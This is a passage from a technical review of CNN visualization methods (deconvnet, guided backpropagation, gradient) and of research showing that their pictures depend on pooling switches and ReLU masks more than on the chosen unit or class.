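|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 1.75 | 0.1464 | 0.1545 |
| 6, 12, 24 | 1.75 | 0.1387 | 0.1464 |
| 16, 16, 16 | 3.5 | 0.1210 | 0.1156 |
| 12, 24, 48 | 3.5 | 0.1138 | 0.1206 |
| 32, 32, 32 | 7 | 0.0922 | 0.0950 |
| 24, 48, 96 | 7 | 0.0876 | 0.0915 |
| 64, 64, 64 | 14 | 0.0744 | – |
| 48, 96, 192 | 14 | 0.0718 | – |

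On a 0 to 255 scale, the errors range from about 37 levels in the first row to 18 in the last. The pictures in the last row are good copies of the photographs. Even the smallest networks reproduced the edges well, although the colours were much duller.

The best results are less surprising than they look, because 14 bits per value is more than the original image takes up. The smallest networks are better evidence, since their switches can hold at most 22% as much information as the original. The decoder also learned what images tend to look like from tens of thousands of photographs, so some of what it reconstructs may not come from the switches. The paper doesn't report the error of a decoder without switches, which would have shown how much this knowledge contributes. The knowledge can't explain the accurate edges, though, because it doesn't include where the edges are in a particular photograph.

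de La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues say that they do not fully understand why the colours fade. Part of the reason may be that a switch only compares the responses of one filter at four neighbouring positions. An edge changes these responses, so it affects the switches. Inside an evenly coloured region, all four responses are equal whatever the colour, and the switch depends only on the tie rule. The decoder must then infer the colour from the edges around the region, and when it is unsure, the squared error favours something close to the average. Contrast poses a similar problem. If the encoder has no constant terms, halving every value in its input halves every response and leaves all the switches unchanged.

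In five of the six comparisons, training the encoder to classify made the reconstruction slightly worse. De La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues suggest that features useful for classification contain less information about the background and exact positions. The reconstructions did not need learned features, so a sharp reconstruction through switches is not evidence that the encoder has learned anything about objects.

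The experiment also shows that the shortcut Zhao and colleagues noticed with MNIST can occur with natural images, which had been thought safe from it. De La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues suspect that Zhao and colleagues' extra training helped on other collections because of the intermediate terms of the loss, which require the network to reconstruct each layer's activations as well as the final image. Tests of these terms are inconclusive. On MNIST with 100 labels, Zhao and colleagues found that dropping them raised the error from 10.66% to 12.41%, but the second figure varied by almost two points between runs. With 1,000 or 3,000 labels, it made practically no difference. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, the version without them did only 0.21 points worse.

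Unlike the filters that produced these pictures, a deconvnet's filters come from the classifier and were not trained to draw images from switches. The experiment therefore shows how much the switches can supply, but not how much of a given projection comes from them. For this reason, Mahendran and Vedaldi also tested what happens when the chosen unit changes and the switches stay the same.

### Switches against ReLU masks

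Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the switches with the ReLU masks, the other main part of the bottleneck information. They adapted Dosovitskiy and Brox's method so that the inverse network receives switches, masks or both in addition to the classifier's output. The table shows reconstruction errors scaled so that the error with masks alone is 100.

| Extra information | Relative error on validation images |
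|---|---|
| ReLU masks | 100 |
| Switches | 64 |
| Both | 54 |

Switches alone gave a 36% lower error than masks alone, and adding the masks to the switches reduced the error by another 15%. The switches and masks therefore carry some of the same information, but each also carries some that the other lacks.

Storage alone doesn't explain this ranking. In AlexNet, for example, the convolutional layers have about 650,000 mask bits, well above the upper limit for the switches. One likely reason for the switches' advantage is that a mask only shows whether each response was positive. When all four responses in a window are positive, only the switch records where the largest one is.

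A trained inverse network can learn to use whatever it receives, but the backward pass of a deconvnet or of guided backpropagation is fixed, and the ranking there is different. When Mahendran and Vedaldi replaced the switches in these fixed procedures with the centre of each window, the pictures became only slightly less clear. The masks mattered more than the switches to how sharp the pictures were, so the record that carries the most information may not be the one that most affects a projection.

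### Segmentation with stored switches

Networks that label every pixel deliberately use the pooling locations. Noh, Hong and Han (2015), in *Learning Deconvolution Network for Semantic Segmentation*, attached a mirrored decoder to VGG16. The decoder alternates unpooling with learned filters and returns a probability for each class at each pixel. They ran the network on many candidate regions of an image and combined the results. Together with an earlier type of network, it reached 72.5% on PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard segmentation test, the best result at the time without additional training data.

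According to Noh and colleagues, unpooling in the decoder recovers the structure of the particular example, while the learned filters supply shapes typical of the class. SegNet, which Badrinarayanan and colleagues developed independently, uses switches in the same way but leaves out VGG16's fully connected layers. This cuts the encoder from 134 million weights to 14.7 million.

Scores for whole networks are weak evidence of whether switches help, because the networks also differ in size, training and much else. *Understanding Deep Learning Techniques for Image Segmentation* (2019) lists an average overlap between predicted and true regions of 60.1% for SegNet on the CamVid street scenes. Noh and colleagues' network reached 59.8%, and the Fully Convolutional Network (FCN), which enlarges its maps without switches, reached 49.8%.

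Groenendijk and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on depth images, changing only the downsampling and upsampling steps of a simple network. The alternative to switches shrinks the maps with strided convolutions and enlarges them by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new positions with weighted averages of their neighbours. The border score measures how well the predicted borders match the true ones, with 1 being a perfect match.

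| Method | Added weights | Average overlap | Border score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling, unpooling with switches, zeros in the gaps, learned filters | 12.6 million | 0.397 | 0.407 |
| Max pooling, unpooling with switches, nearby maxima in the gaps, learned filters | 12.6 million | 0.410 | 0.454 |
| Strided convolution, interpolation | 12.6 million | 0.403 | 0.426 |
| Strided convolution, interpolation, learned filters | 25.1 million | 0.410 | 0.430 |

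Unpooling with zeros in the gaps came last on both measures, even behind the strided version with the same number of added weights. When nearby maxima filled the gaps instead, the same 2×2 pooling gave the best border score in the table, and 3×3 pooling raised it to 0.487. Storing positions can therefore accompany better borders, but the result depends on how the decoder fills the gaps. The comparison does not show how much the stored positions themselves contribute, because the downsampling changes along with the upsampling.

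Sharp borders drawn by a decoder with switches are not evidence that the upper layer's features are precise. SegNet pools five times with 2×2 windows, so one position in the top layer corresponds to a block of 32×32 pixels. Unpooling a value through five layers uses five 2-bit switches, and these 10 bits are exactly enough to pick one of the block's 1,024 pixels. Even if the top layer represents only that there is a car somewhere in the block, the decoder could still place the car's outline to the pixel, because the lower layers recorded where the edges were.

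This also causes trouble when someone edits the upper features before decoding them, for instance to turn a face to one side. De La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues warn that the switches still hold the positions from the original image, so they would have to change as well. Decoding the upper layer's activations without switches, as Dosovitskiy and Brox did, shows how precisely that layer represents a shape. With AlexNet's upper layers, this gives the right colours in roughly the right places, but a blurred outline.

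## 2015 to 2016: testing whether the projection reflects the chosen neuron

A trained decoder can rebuild much of an image from switches alone. A deconvnet has had no such training, so its pictures could still depend mostly on the chosen neuron. In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this for the deconvnet, the gradient and guided backpropagation by keeping everything the forward pass recorded, choosing a different neuron and checking whether the picture changed.

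### A function of two inputs

In their analysis, a projection has two inputs:

$$\hat x=B(e,r).$$

Here e is a list with a 1 for the chosen unit and a 0 for every other unit in its layer. The bottleneck information, r, consists of the switches, the ReLU masks or both, depending on the method.

In ordinary use of a deconvnet, choosing a different unit changes both inputs. To study unit i, Zeiler and Fergus searched a large collection for an image x* that strongly excites it and then computed $B(e_i, r(x^*))$. The first input specifies the unit directly, and the second also depends on the unit because the image was chosen to excite it. If B ignored e and only traced the outlines in the image it received, a unit for dog faces would still get pictures of dog faces and a unit for lettering would still get pictures of lettering, so the method would appear to work.

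In a single layer, the choice of unit clearly does matter. Take the map X from the 4×4 example, with its pooled rows (3, 2) and (2, 4), and compare two units. The first has the weights used before, with rows (1, −1) and (0.5, 0.5), and an activation of 4. The second has rows (−1, 1) and (1, 0.5), and an activation of 3. Their deconvnet projections are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&4&0&0\\0&0&2&0\\2&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&0&3&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&1.5&0\\3&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

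The switches restrict both pictures to the same four positions, and the unit determines how much each position gets. After many layers, the differences between units might grow or average out, and the formulas alone don't determine which.

In a network without pooling, r is empty for the deconvnet, and the picture depends only on e.

### Eight ways to reverse the layers

Mahendran and Vedaldi first tested which steps make the pictures sharp. They reversed max pooling in two ways, either with the switches or by placing each value at the centre of its window. At the ReLU, they either left the signal alone, applied the forward mask, applied a backward ReLU, or did both. This gives eight procedures, which differ in what they take from the forward pass:

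| Rule at the ReLU | Record used, with switches | Record used, with window centres |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the signal unchanged | switches | none |
| Forward mask | switches and masks (the gradient) | masks |
| Backward ReLU | switches (the deconvnet) | none |
| Forward mask and backward ReLU | switches and masks (guided backpropagation) | masks |

They projected the most active unit in the last pooling layer of VGG-16 for a photograph of a trilobite. The 2016 paper names AlexNet in the text and VGG-16 in the figure caption, but the revised version in Mahendran's thesis, *Self-Supervised Learning Using Motion and Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), gives VGG-16 in both places and adds two more photographs.

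The backward ReLU made the largest difference, followed by the masks and then the switches. The gradient, which uses both switches and masks, produced only a fuzzy patch. Adding the backward ReLU to it, which gives guided backpropagation, brought out the edges of the object. Guided backpropagation using window centres instead of switches was arguably crisper than the deconvnet with switches.

This seems to contradict Springenberg and colleagues, who found that the deconvnet failed completely without switches. But as the table shows, guided backpropagation still has the masks when it loses the switches, whereas the deconvnet has no other record of where this image's edges are. So the switches matter little to sharpness only when another record can replace them.

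### Changing the unit

For the main test, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and kept the bottleneck information fixed. They then started the backward pass from three different inputs:

- the most active unit,
- a second unit chosen at random from those that gave a non-zero picture,
- a random mixture of all the units, with no negative values.

They did this for the last pooling layer and for the layer of class scores, with all three methods. The pictures barely differed, especially those that started from the class scores. A random mixture doesn't correspond to any feature the network has learned, but it produced much the same picture of a house as the strongest unit did. They conclude that the bottleneck information mainly determines the output and that these methods "provide poor direct characterizations of neurons". In the thesis, Mahendran limits this conclusion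 to deep networks.

The comparison is by eye, with no measure of how similar the pictures are. Each picture's values were also rescaled before printing, so a change in overall strength would not show. Even so, a method that revealed what a unit detects should not give the same pattern for a unit and for noise. The gradient result is the least secure of the three, since *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* later reported that the gradient picture changes greatly with the chosen class in VGG16.

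Pictures from the two layers did differ in size. Those from the pooling layer covered a limited area around the unit's position. Much of this comes from the architecture, though it could look as if the method had located a feature. If two layers have filters three positions wide and every weight equals 1, a single 1 sent down through them reaches five positions with the values 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, because more paths lead to the middle than to the ends. A third layer gives 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. Mahendran and Vedaldi found the same fading towards the edges in VGG16 with random filter weights and no bottleneck information. When they raised the values of a guided backpropagation picture to the power 0.1, which turns a thousandth of the maximum into about half of it, the rest of the receptive field became visible.

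Mahendran and Vedaldi also found that the gradient and guided backpropagation pick out the foreground, which they attribute to the forward record. On their account, both methods highlight whatever object the network detected, regardless of the class chosen. This changes the interpretation of Simonyan and colleagues' earlier success in locating objects with the gradient of a class score, which had suggested that the chosen class directed the gradient to the object. The deconvnet, by contrast, gave a nearly uniform response across the image.

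*Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a test of class sensitivity with human judges. The researchers took photographs containing objects from exactly two categories, projected the score of one category, and asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of the two the projection showed. With 90 image-category pairs and nine answers for each, people were right 53.33% of the time for the deconvnet and 44.44% for guided backpropagation. Guessing would give 50%. If the nine people who saw the same projection tended to agree, the margin of error is around ten points, so neither method did clearly better or worse than guessing. Multiplying the guided backpropagation projection by a coarse heat map that depends on the class raised accuracy to 61.23%.

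A second experiment in the same paper suggests that such pictures can still influence people. It used only images that both AlexNet and VGG16 had classified correctly. People who saw guided backpropagation pictures from both networks rated VGG16, the more accurate network, slightly more reliable, by 1.00 on a scale from −2 to 2. But if the pictures barely depend on the class, people must have judged by something else, such as sharpness, which pictures from a less accurate network could also have.

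### Phase without amplitude

Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the bottleneck information to phase in a Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which sets its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. In one dimension, a wave has the form

$$A\cos(\omega x+\theta),$$

and adding Δθ to the phase θ moves it by −Δθ/ω. A wave that repeats every eight pixels moves by two pixels if its phase changes by a quarter of a cycle. A change of half a cycle reverses its sign.

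The edges in an image remain recognisable if its amplitudes are replaced with random ones and its phases stay the same, because the position of an edge depends on how the waves line up, which the phases determine. For example, the sum sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + … jumps from a low value to a high one at x = 0 because every term rises through zero there. With any other positive amplitudes, every term still does so, and the brightness still increases at that point.

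In the analogy, the chosen unit supplies the amplitudes and the information recorded during the forward pass supplies the phases, since switches store positions but not strengths. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared an image with random amplitudes with deconvnet and guided backpropagation images generated from random positive values. The edges of the original image remained visible in all of them.

The backward ReLU corresponds to the sign of the wave. Suppose two feature maps have the same edge filter, (−1, 1), and both respond to an edge that goes from dark to bright. If the signals 2 and −2 reach them on the backward pass, the gradient adds (−2, 2) and (2, −2), and the edge disappears. The deconvnet sets the −2 to zero and produces (−2, 2), which goes from dark to bright as in the image. Removing negative signals therefore prevents edges from cancelling out or appearing reversed. It also removes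 information about the chosen unit, since the −2 meant that one of the two features lowers the unit's activation.

The comparison is limited because phases and amplitudes together give back the exact image, whereas switches and masks are coarse, and the deconvnet uses no masks. Still, the analogy makes it less surprising that a picture started from noise can look like the photograph.

### Finding the object

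Mahendran and Vedaldi also measured how well the pictures locate objects. They used 4,276 ImageNet images in which people had marked the foreground object. The images covered 445 categories, only 215 of which were among the 1,000 the networks had learned. For each image, they projected the highest class score down to the pixels and gave the result to GrabCut, an algorithm that extends a rough indication of an object to a full outline. As a baseline, they gave GrabCut the same blurred blob for every image. They measured overlap, which is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area they cover together.

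| Starting map for GrabCut | Pixels labelled correctly | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, AlexNet | 82.8% | 57.1% |
| Guided backpropagation, AlexNet | 82.3% | 55.6% |
| Deconvnet, AlexNet | 75.9% | 48.3% |
| Gradient, VGG16 | 82.5% | 56.3% |
| Guided backpropagation, VGG16 | 83.3% | 56.3% |
| Deconvnet, VGG16 | 76.5% | 48.2% |
| Fixed blob | 79.0% | 46.3% |

The deconvnet did about as well as a blob that contains no information about the image. The deconvnet's overlap was two points higher, but it labelled fewer pixels correctly. The gradient came close to the 57.3% achieved by an earlier method that used far more annotation, including object boxes for 60,000 images.

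In VGG16, guided backpropagation differs from the deconvnet only by adding the forward mask, which raised the overlap from 48.2% to 56.3%. So the switches preserve the edges of the whole scene, but the masks are needed to distinguish the object from its background.

Much of the overlap comes from GrabCut itself, as the blob's score shows. GrabCut also seems to work better with diffuse maps. Guided backpropagation gave sharper pictures than the gradient but did no better on the test, and Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that this is because maps that concentrate on outlines can leave holes in the segmented object. The test always used the class with the highest score, so a method that highlights the main object whatever the class would do just as well. A high overlap is therefore not evidence of class sensitivity.

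### Removing regions in order of importance

The region-removal test of Samek and colleagues asks whether a picture highlights the areas that matter to the classifier, whether or not they belong to the object. They had ranked the squares of an image by their projected values and replaced them one by one with random pixels. To score a ranking, let $f(x^{(k)})$ be the class score after k replacements. After L replacements, the score of the ranking is

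$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big)\Big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean the average over all images. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Suppose a class score starts at 10 and one ranking reduces it to 7, 5 and 4. The drops are 0, 3, 5 and 6, and their average is 3.5. Another ranking reduces it to 9, 7 and 4, which gives an average drop of 2.5. Both end at 4, but the first ranking found the important squares sooner.

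The deconvnet came second on all three collections of photographs, behind layer-wise relevance propagation and ahead of the gradient. On SUN397, the gradient's ranking was worse than a random order. The classifier had learned from a different collection of scenes, and Samek and colleagues suggest that its gradients are less reliable on images unlike its training data. The gradient also measures how changes to the image would affect the score, which is different from explaining the score the network gave. *Evaluating the Visualization of What a DNN Has Learned* (Samek et al., 2017), the journal version of the study, gives the example of a scooter on an empty street. The gradient can be large on the street because adding scooter-like shapes there would raise the score, even though the street has little to do with why the network recognised this scooter.

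In the journal version, the researchers repeated the test with squares of other sizes. The deconvnet beat the gradient only with the larger squares, 9×9 and 19×19 pixels, and had no advantage with squares of 5×5 or smaller. They point out that deconvnet pictures contain many patterns that look like the network's own filters, which are 11 pixels wide in the first layer. Replacing a large square destroys the whole pattern a filter responds to, while replacing a few pixels hardly affects it. If they are right, a deconvnet can show roughly which area matters, but its fine detail doesn't reliably show which pixels do.

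Which method does better therefore depends on the test. The gradient was much better at finding objects, and the deconvnet was better at ranking large squares. Neither result shows that the picture reflects the chosen unit, because Samek and colleagues also projected only the predicted class. A stricter version of their test would rank the squares using the projection of an unrelated class. If the score of the predicted class fell just as fast, the ranking would depend little on which class was projected.

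*Grad-CAM* also compared guided backpropagation with the effect of covering parts of the image. It masked patches of 2,510 images and recorded how much the score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the guided backpropagation pictures was only 0.168, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

### Nine images instead of one

Zeiler and Fergus used the deconvnet somewhat differently from these tests. They projected units in the convolutional layers, not class scores, a difference that Simonyan and colleagues had already noted in 2013. They also relied on nine images per feature map instead of one. So the most striking results of the swap test are for class scores, which Zeiler and Fergus did not project.

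The choice of images carries information about a feature map. Choosing nine images out of 50,000 can convey up to about 122 bits. If all nine contain dog faces, the map very probably responds to something that dog faces have in common. Mahendran and Vedaldi accept this, and write that the image already represents the unit before the deconvnet is applied. The deconvnet's role is to highlight the image regions that caused the activation.

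This is a good defence of the figures in the 2013 paper but a weaker one of the deconvnet, because the patches alone contain all the information that comes from choosing the images. To add anything, the projections must highlight the right part of each patch. If a different unit at the same position would highlight the same part, the projections add nothing specific to this unit.

The strength of this objection depends on the layer. The last pooling layer of AlexNet corresponds to layer 5 in the 2013 network, so the swap test is direct evidence against the method there. Mahendran and Vedaldi did not show the test for layers 2 to 4. The choice of unit mattered even less for class scores than for the last pooling layer, so it may well matter more in lower layers, as it does in the single layer of the 4×4 example. But units in lower layers also have smaller receptive fields, so the patches leave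 less for a projection to clarify. Mahendran and Vedaldi also used a different network because they could not obtain Zeiler and Fergus's modified AlexNet, and their deconvnet pictures looked less sharp than the published ones.

The feature map that seemed to respond to grass is the hardest case because its projections left out most of the foreground objects. If the switches alone determined the projections, the objects might be expected to appear too, so their omission suggests that the choice of unit had some effect. But grass is full of fine edges, and a deconvnet tends to draw edges wherever they are. One could test this by keeping the nine images and their switches and projecting a different feature map from the same position. If the objects appeared, the grass in the original projections would be at least partly due to the choice of unit. If the grass remained, the nine patches would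 still suggest that the original map responds to grass, but the projections would not add to the evidence.

Mahendran later wanted to see what individual units had learned in a network trained without labels, but found all three backward methods unsuitable. Mahendran's thesis instead uses images optimised to excite a unit. The optimisation starts from noise and updates the switches and masks at every step, so they don't depend on a chosen photograph.

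Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) tried to make the backward pass itself more selective. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, they send the signal down through a probabilistic competition between units and add a contrastive step to make the maps more discriminative. Mahendran thinks this largely solves the lack of dependence on the chosen unit, but in 2018 still found it unclear how the method overcomes the influence of the forward record.

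## 2018 to 2023: image recovery, random weights and class labels

The 2016 swap test showed that a projection barely changes with the chosen unit, but it did not explain why. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) looked for the reason in networks with random weights, where a recognisable picture cannot come from learned features. They derived that guided backpropagation still reconstructs the input image, and argued that the deconvnet does much the same if the network has max pooling.

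### Why random filters redraw a patch

Their simplest network has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that computes the class scores. Let $y_j$ be the image patch at position j, written as a list of pixel values, and $w_i$ the weights of filter i. The score of one class is

$$S=\sum_i\sum_j v_{ij}\,\max\!\left(0,\;w_i^{\top}y_j\right),$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the weight that this class puts on filter i at position j. All the weights in both layers are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c.

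In the backward pass, each method adds up copies of the filters at every position. The gradient and guided backpropagation apply a forward mask, which keeps only the filters that responded positively to the patch. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation apply a backward ReLU, which drops the filters with negative class weights.

A two-pixel patch illustrates the effect of selecting only the filters that respond positively. The patch is (3, 1), and the eight filters have length 1 and point in evenly spaced directions. Four of them, (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71), respond positively. Their sum is (2.41, 1), which points in nearly the same direction as the patch. The other four are their opposites, so all eight add up to zero.

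The general argument splits each random filter into a part along the patch and a part at right angles to it. Only the part along the patch decides whether the filter responds positively. The part at right angles is equally likely to point either way, so it averages to zero over the filters that respond. The part along the patch is positive for all of these filters, so it does not cancel. If the filters that did not respond count as zero, the average is

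$$\mathbb E\!\left[w\,\mathbf 1[w^{\top}y>0]\right]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

The class weights are independent of the filters, so the two averages can simply be multiplied:

| Method | Average class weight | Average filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.4c along the patch | noise |
| Deconvnet | 0.4c | 0 | noise |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.4c | 0.4c along the patch | the patch |

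Where an average is zero, only random fluctuations remain, which appear as noise. Guided backpropagation reproduces every patch, and the overlapping patches add up to roughly the whole image. The choice of class makes no difference because the positive weights of every class have the same average.

The derivation assumes that there are many filters and that all patches have about the same length, and it ignores the image border. The equal-length assumption is rough for a photograph. Each patch is divided by its own length, so a dark patch comes out as strong as a bright one. The paper's acknowledgements thank Leon Sixt for finding an error in the proof of this result but don't describe it. The symmetry argument above is short enough to check by hand.

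An error of ε requires roughly p/ε² filters, where p is the number of weights in a filter. For 3×3 filters on a colour image and an error of 0.1, Nie and colleagues estimate that thousands of filters are enough. The result depends on the filters being small, because a fully connected unit has a weight for each of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour image, and the same formula then gives about 15 million units.

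The experiments were consistent with this. With 256 random 7×7 filters and a photograph of a tabby cat, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the gradient and the deconvnet produced noise. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a 64×64 image, a fully connected network gave a worse result than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

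### What max pooling does for the deconvnet

Adding max pooling to the random convolutional network made the deconvnet's picture recognisable and hardly affected the other two. The switches give the deconvnet a connection to the image that it otherwise lacks. After a ReLU, the largest value in a window is positive unless the whole window is zero, so a switch usually marks a position where the filter responded. Nie and colleagues therefore treat "selected by max pooling" and "responded positively" as equivalent. With this approximation, the deconvnet's formula becomes the same as that of guided backpropagation.

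Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can fail in two ways. A positive response receives no signal if another response in its window is larger. The signal also reaches windows of zeros, where the filter did not respond. Adding filters does not remove these errors, which they suggest may cause the texture-like patterns in deconvnet pictures.

The approximation also has substantial errors. In each window, the deconvnet places every filter with a positive class weight once, whether or not the filter responded. Since random filters average to zero, the filters placed across the whole window also average to zero, so the output can retain only differences between positions. Without the ReLU, in a window with two positions whose patches are $y_1$ and $y_2$, the first position wins when $w^{\top}(y_1-y_2)$ is positive. By the same symmetry argument, the filters placed there average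 to a vector along $y_1-y_2$.

The deconvnet in a random network thus produces an image closer to the contrast between neighbouring patches than to a copy of each patch, which is enough to make a cat recognisable. This fits the experiment of de La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues, in which trained decoders recovered edges much better than colours from the switches.

### Switches or masks

The derivation appears to conflict with the 2016 results. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the backward ReLU affected a picture's sharpness most, followed by the ReLU masks and then the switches. But in the random network, the deconvnet depends entirely on the switches.

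The conflict disappears once the two requirements for a picture are separated. The class weights must not average to zero, and the filters must depend on the image. Only the backward ReLU meets the first requirement, but either masks or switches can meet the second:

| Backward ReLU | Forward record | Picture in a random network |
|---|---|---|
| No | masks, with or without switches | noise |
| Yes | none | noise |
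| Yes | switches | the image, with artefacts |
| Yes | masks, with or without switches | the image |

Removing the backward ReLU always destroys the picture, while removing the switches destroys it only if no masks replace them. The result is less clear-cut in a trained network, where the gradient gave Mahendran and Vedaldi a fuzzy patch rather than pure noise.

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) studied layer-wise relevance propagation and found nearly identical pictures for the three most probable classes and for ten classes chosen at random. They attribute this lack of class sensitivity to the masks and switches recorded in the forward pass, because these determine which units can receive a signal, and those units are the same for every class.

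This cannot be the whole explanation, because the gradient uses both masks and switches and still changes with the class. To see the difference in the two-pixel patch, suppose class A gives the four filters that responded the weights 2, −1, 1 and −2, in the order listed above, and class B gives them the same weights with opposite signs.

| | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | (−0.12, 1.71) | (2, 1) |
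| Class B | (0.12, −1.71) | (2.12, −0.71) |

The two classes give every filter weights of opposite sign, and the gradient reverses direction from one class to the other. Guided backpropagation gives two vectors that both point roughly towards the patch (3, 1), because it adds up only the filters that responded, all with positive weights. With hundreds of filters, the two vectors would be even closer. The layout of the image comes from the forward record, while the backward ReLU removes most of the class information.

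### Deeper networks

Nie and colleagues extend the result to deep networks with random weights by arguing that the signals reaching the first layer are still approximately independent and normally distributed around zero. In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced the fine detail of the photograph, while the gradient produced noise.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) question the independence assumption in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, because once one layer's backward signal resembles that layer's activations, the two are no longer independent. They prove that if a layer's filters have equal length and are at right angles to each other, a signal that matches the layer's activations gives a better copy of the layer's input than a random signal does. Filters with many random weights nearly satisfy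 this condition. Trained VGG16 filters satisfy it less well, and the resulting pictures resemble the input less.

They also show that the weights need not be normally distributed, as long as no direction is more likely than another. In their tests, other weights with this property worked about as well as normally distributed ones, but drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 distorted the colours.

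### Changing the class in a trained network

Nie and colleagues then took 10,000 ImageNet images, chose two classes at random for each, and measured the distance between the pictures produced for those two classes. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. In the trained VGG-16, it was slightly larger for the deconvnet than for guided backpropagation.

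This is far stronger evidence than the swap test, which used three starting signals and one photograph, and it covers a different network. But a large distance alone does not show that a picture is informative about the class. The gradient's distance was also large in the random VGG-16, where its pictures are noise and the classes have no meaning. Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet clearly fail the test, but the gradient's success shows only that it meets a minimum requirement.

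In the "panda" experiment, Nie and colleagues changed the image instead, adding a tiny perturbation to a photograph of a panda so that the trained VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. Such an attack changes each pixel's value slightly in a direction that increases the network's error. The gradient picture changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation and deconvnet pictures still showed the panda almost exactly as before.

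A picture of a panda poorly explains the answer "busby", but image recovery would produce one because the image had hardly changed. The change in the gradient is harder to interpret. It may reflect the new class, but small changes to an image can alter a gradient even when the class stays the same. A control with a random perturbation of the same size would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

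For trained networks, the theory relies on an observation about VGG-16. Nie and colleagues compared two randomly chosen units in the first fully connected layer and found that the histograms of their incoming weights were nearly identical. They inferred that all units in this layer produce almost the same picture, and that any positively weighted mixture of them does too. The conclusion fits the experiments, but the histograms support it only weakly, because two units can have the same histogram and still respond to opposite patterns. For example, this happens if one unit has weights (1, −1) and the other has weights (−1, 1).

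### What trained layers remove

Image recovery in a trained network is only partial. Trained filters cover a small part of all possible patterns, and a patch that activates none of them disappears. For example, first-layer filters mostly detect edges, so uniform surfaces tend to disappear. Nie and colleagues compared guided backpropagation with a simple edge detector that subtracts from each pixel the one to its left. The pictures were similar, but guided backpropagation also removed some of the background.

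To find out which layers do the filtering, they gave VGG-16 its trained weights only up to a certain layer and left the rest random. Guided backpropagation removed more of the image as more convolutional layers received trained weights. Adding trained weights beyond the first convolution of the fifth block made almost no difference, even though the later layers include the fully connected ones that determine the class.

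They also made one layer random in an otherwise trained network:

| Random layer | Guided backpropagation picture |
|---|---|
| First convolution, block 1 | blurry |
| First convolution, block 3 | clean, with much of the background |
| First convolution, block 5 | clean, without the background |

The pictures therefore contain information about the trained network. If an object remains when its background disappears, the object activated filters that the background did not. This is a good reason to regard guided backpropagation as more than an ordinary edge detector, although it filters the image in the same way for every class.

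### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this kind of experiment into a general test. If a picture explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network's weights are randomised. They randomised the weights cumulatively from the top layer down until the whole network was random, and in a second version randomised a single layer while the others kept their trained weights. In a third test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks memorised for more than 95% of the training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones.

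The main comparison covered these methods:

- the gradient, and the gradient multiplied by the input,
- integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one,
- SmoothGrad, which averages the pictures from noisy copies of the image,
- guided backpropagation,
- Grad-CAM's coarse heat map, alone and multiplied by guided backpropagation.

The experiments used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They did not test the deconvnet.

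The gradient and Grad-CAM passed the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, but guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM failed. Adebayo and colleagues report no change in the pictures from the two methods that failed, however many layers they randomised. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation picture of a digit changed but still highlighted most of the digit. They also show an X-ray of a hand for which guided backpropagation gave virtually the same picture with a trained network and a completely random one.

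The claim that the guided backpropagation pictures do not change at all is too strong. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the pictures identical when the early layers were randomised. Nie and colleagues also got a blurry picture from a random first layer, which shows that early weights matter. The X-ray comparison may have the same problem, since it randomised every layer. The result for the later layers is better supported, because other researchers reproduced it with their own code.

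Adebayo and colleagues use a small calculation to show why such pictures resemble edge detection. Their network has a single 3×3 filter and sums its responses after a ReLU. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on the filter's weights and on the ReLU mask, which records which of the nine nearby units are active. In an even region the mask is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the mask changes, which makes the edge visible in the gradient whatever the weights are.

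*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting attribution methods, still uses guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails a sanity check.

### Why later layers lose their influence

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran the randomisation test on more methods. The deconvnet failed, as did guided backpropagation, excitation backpropagation and the most common forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT was the only tested method with modified backward rules that passed.

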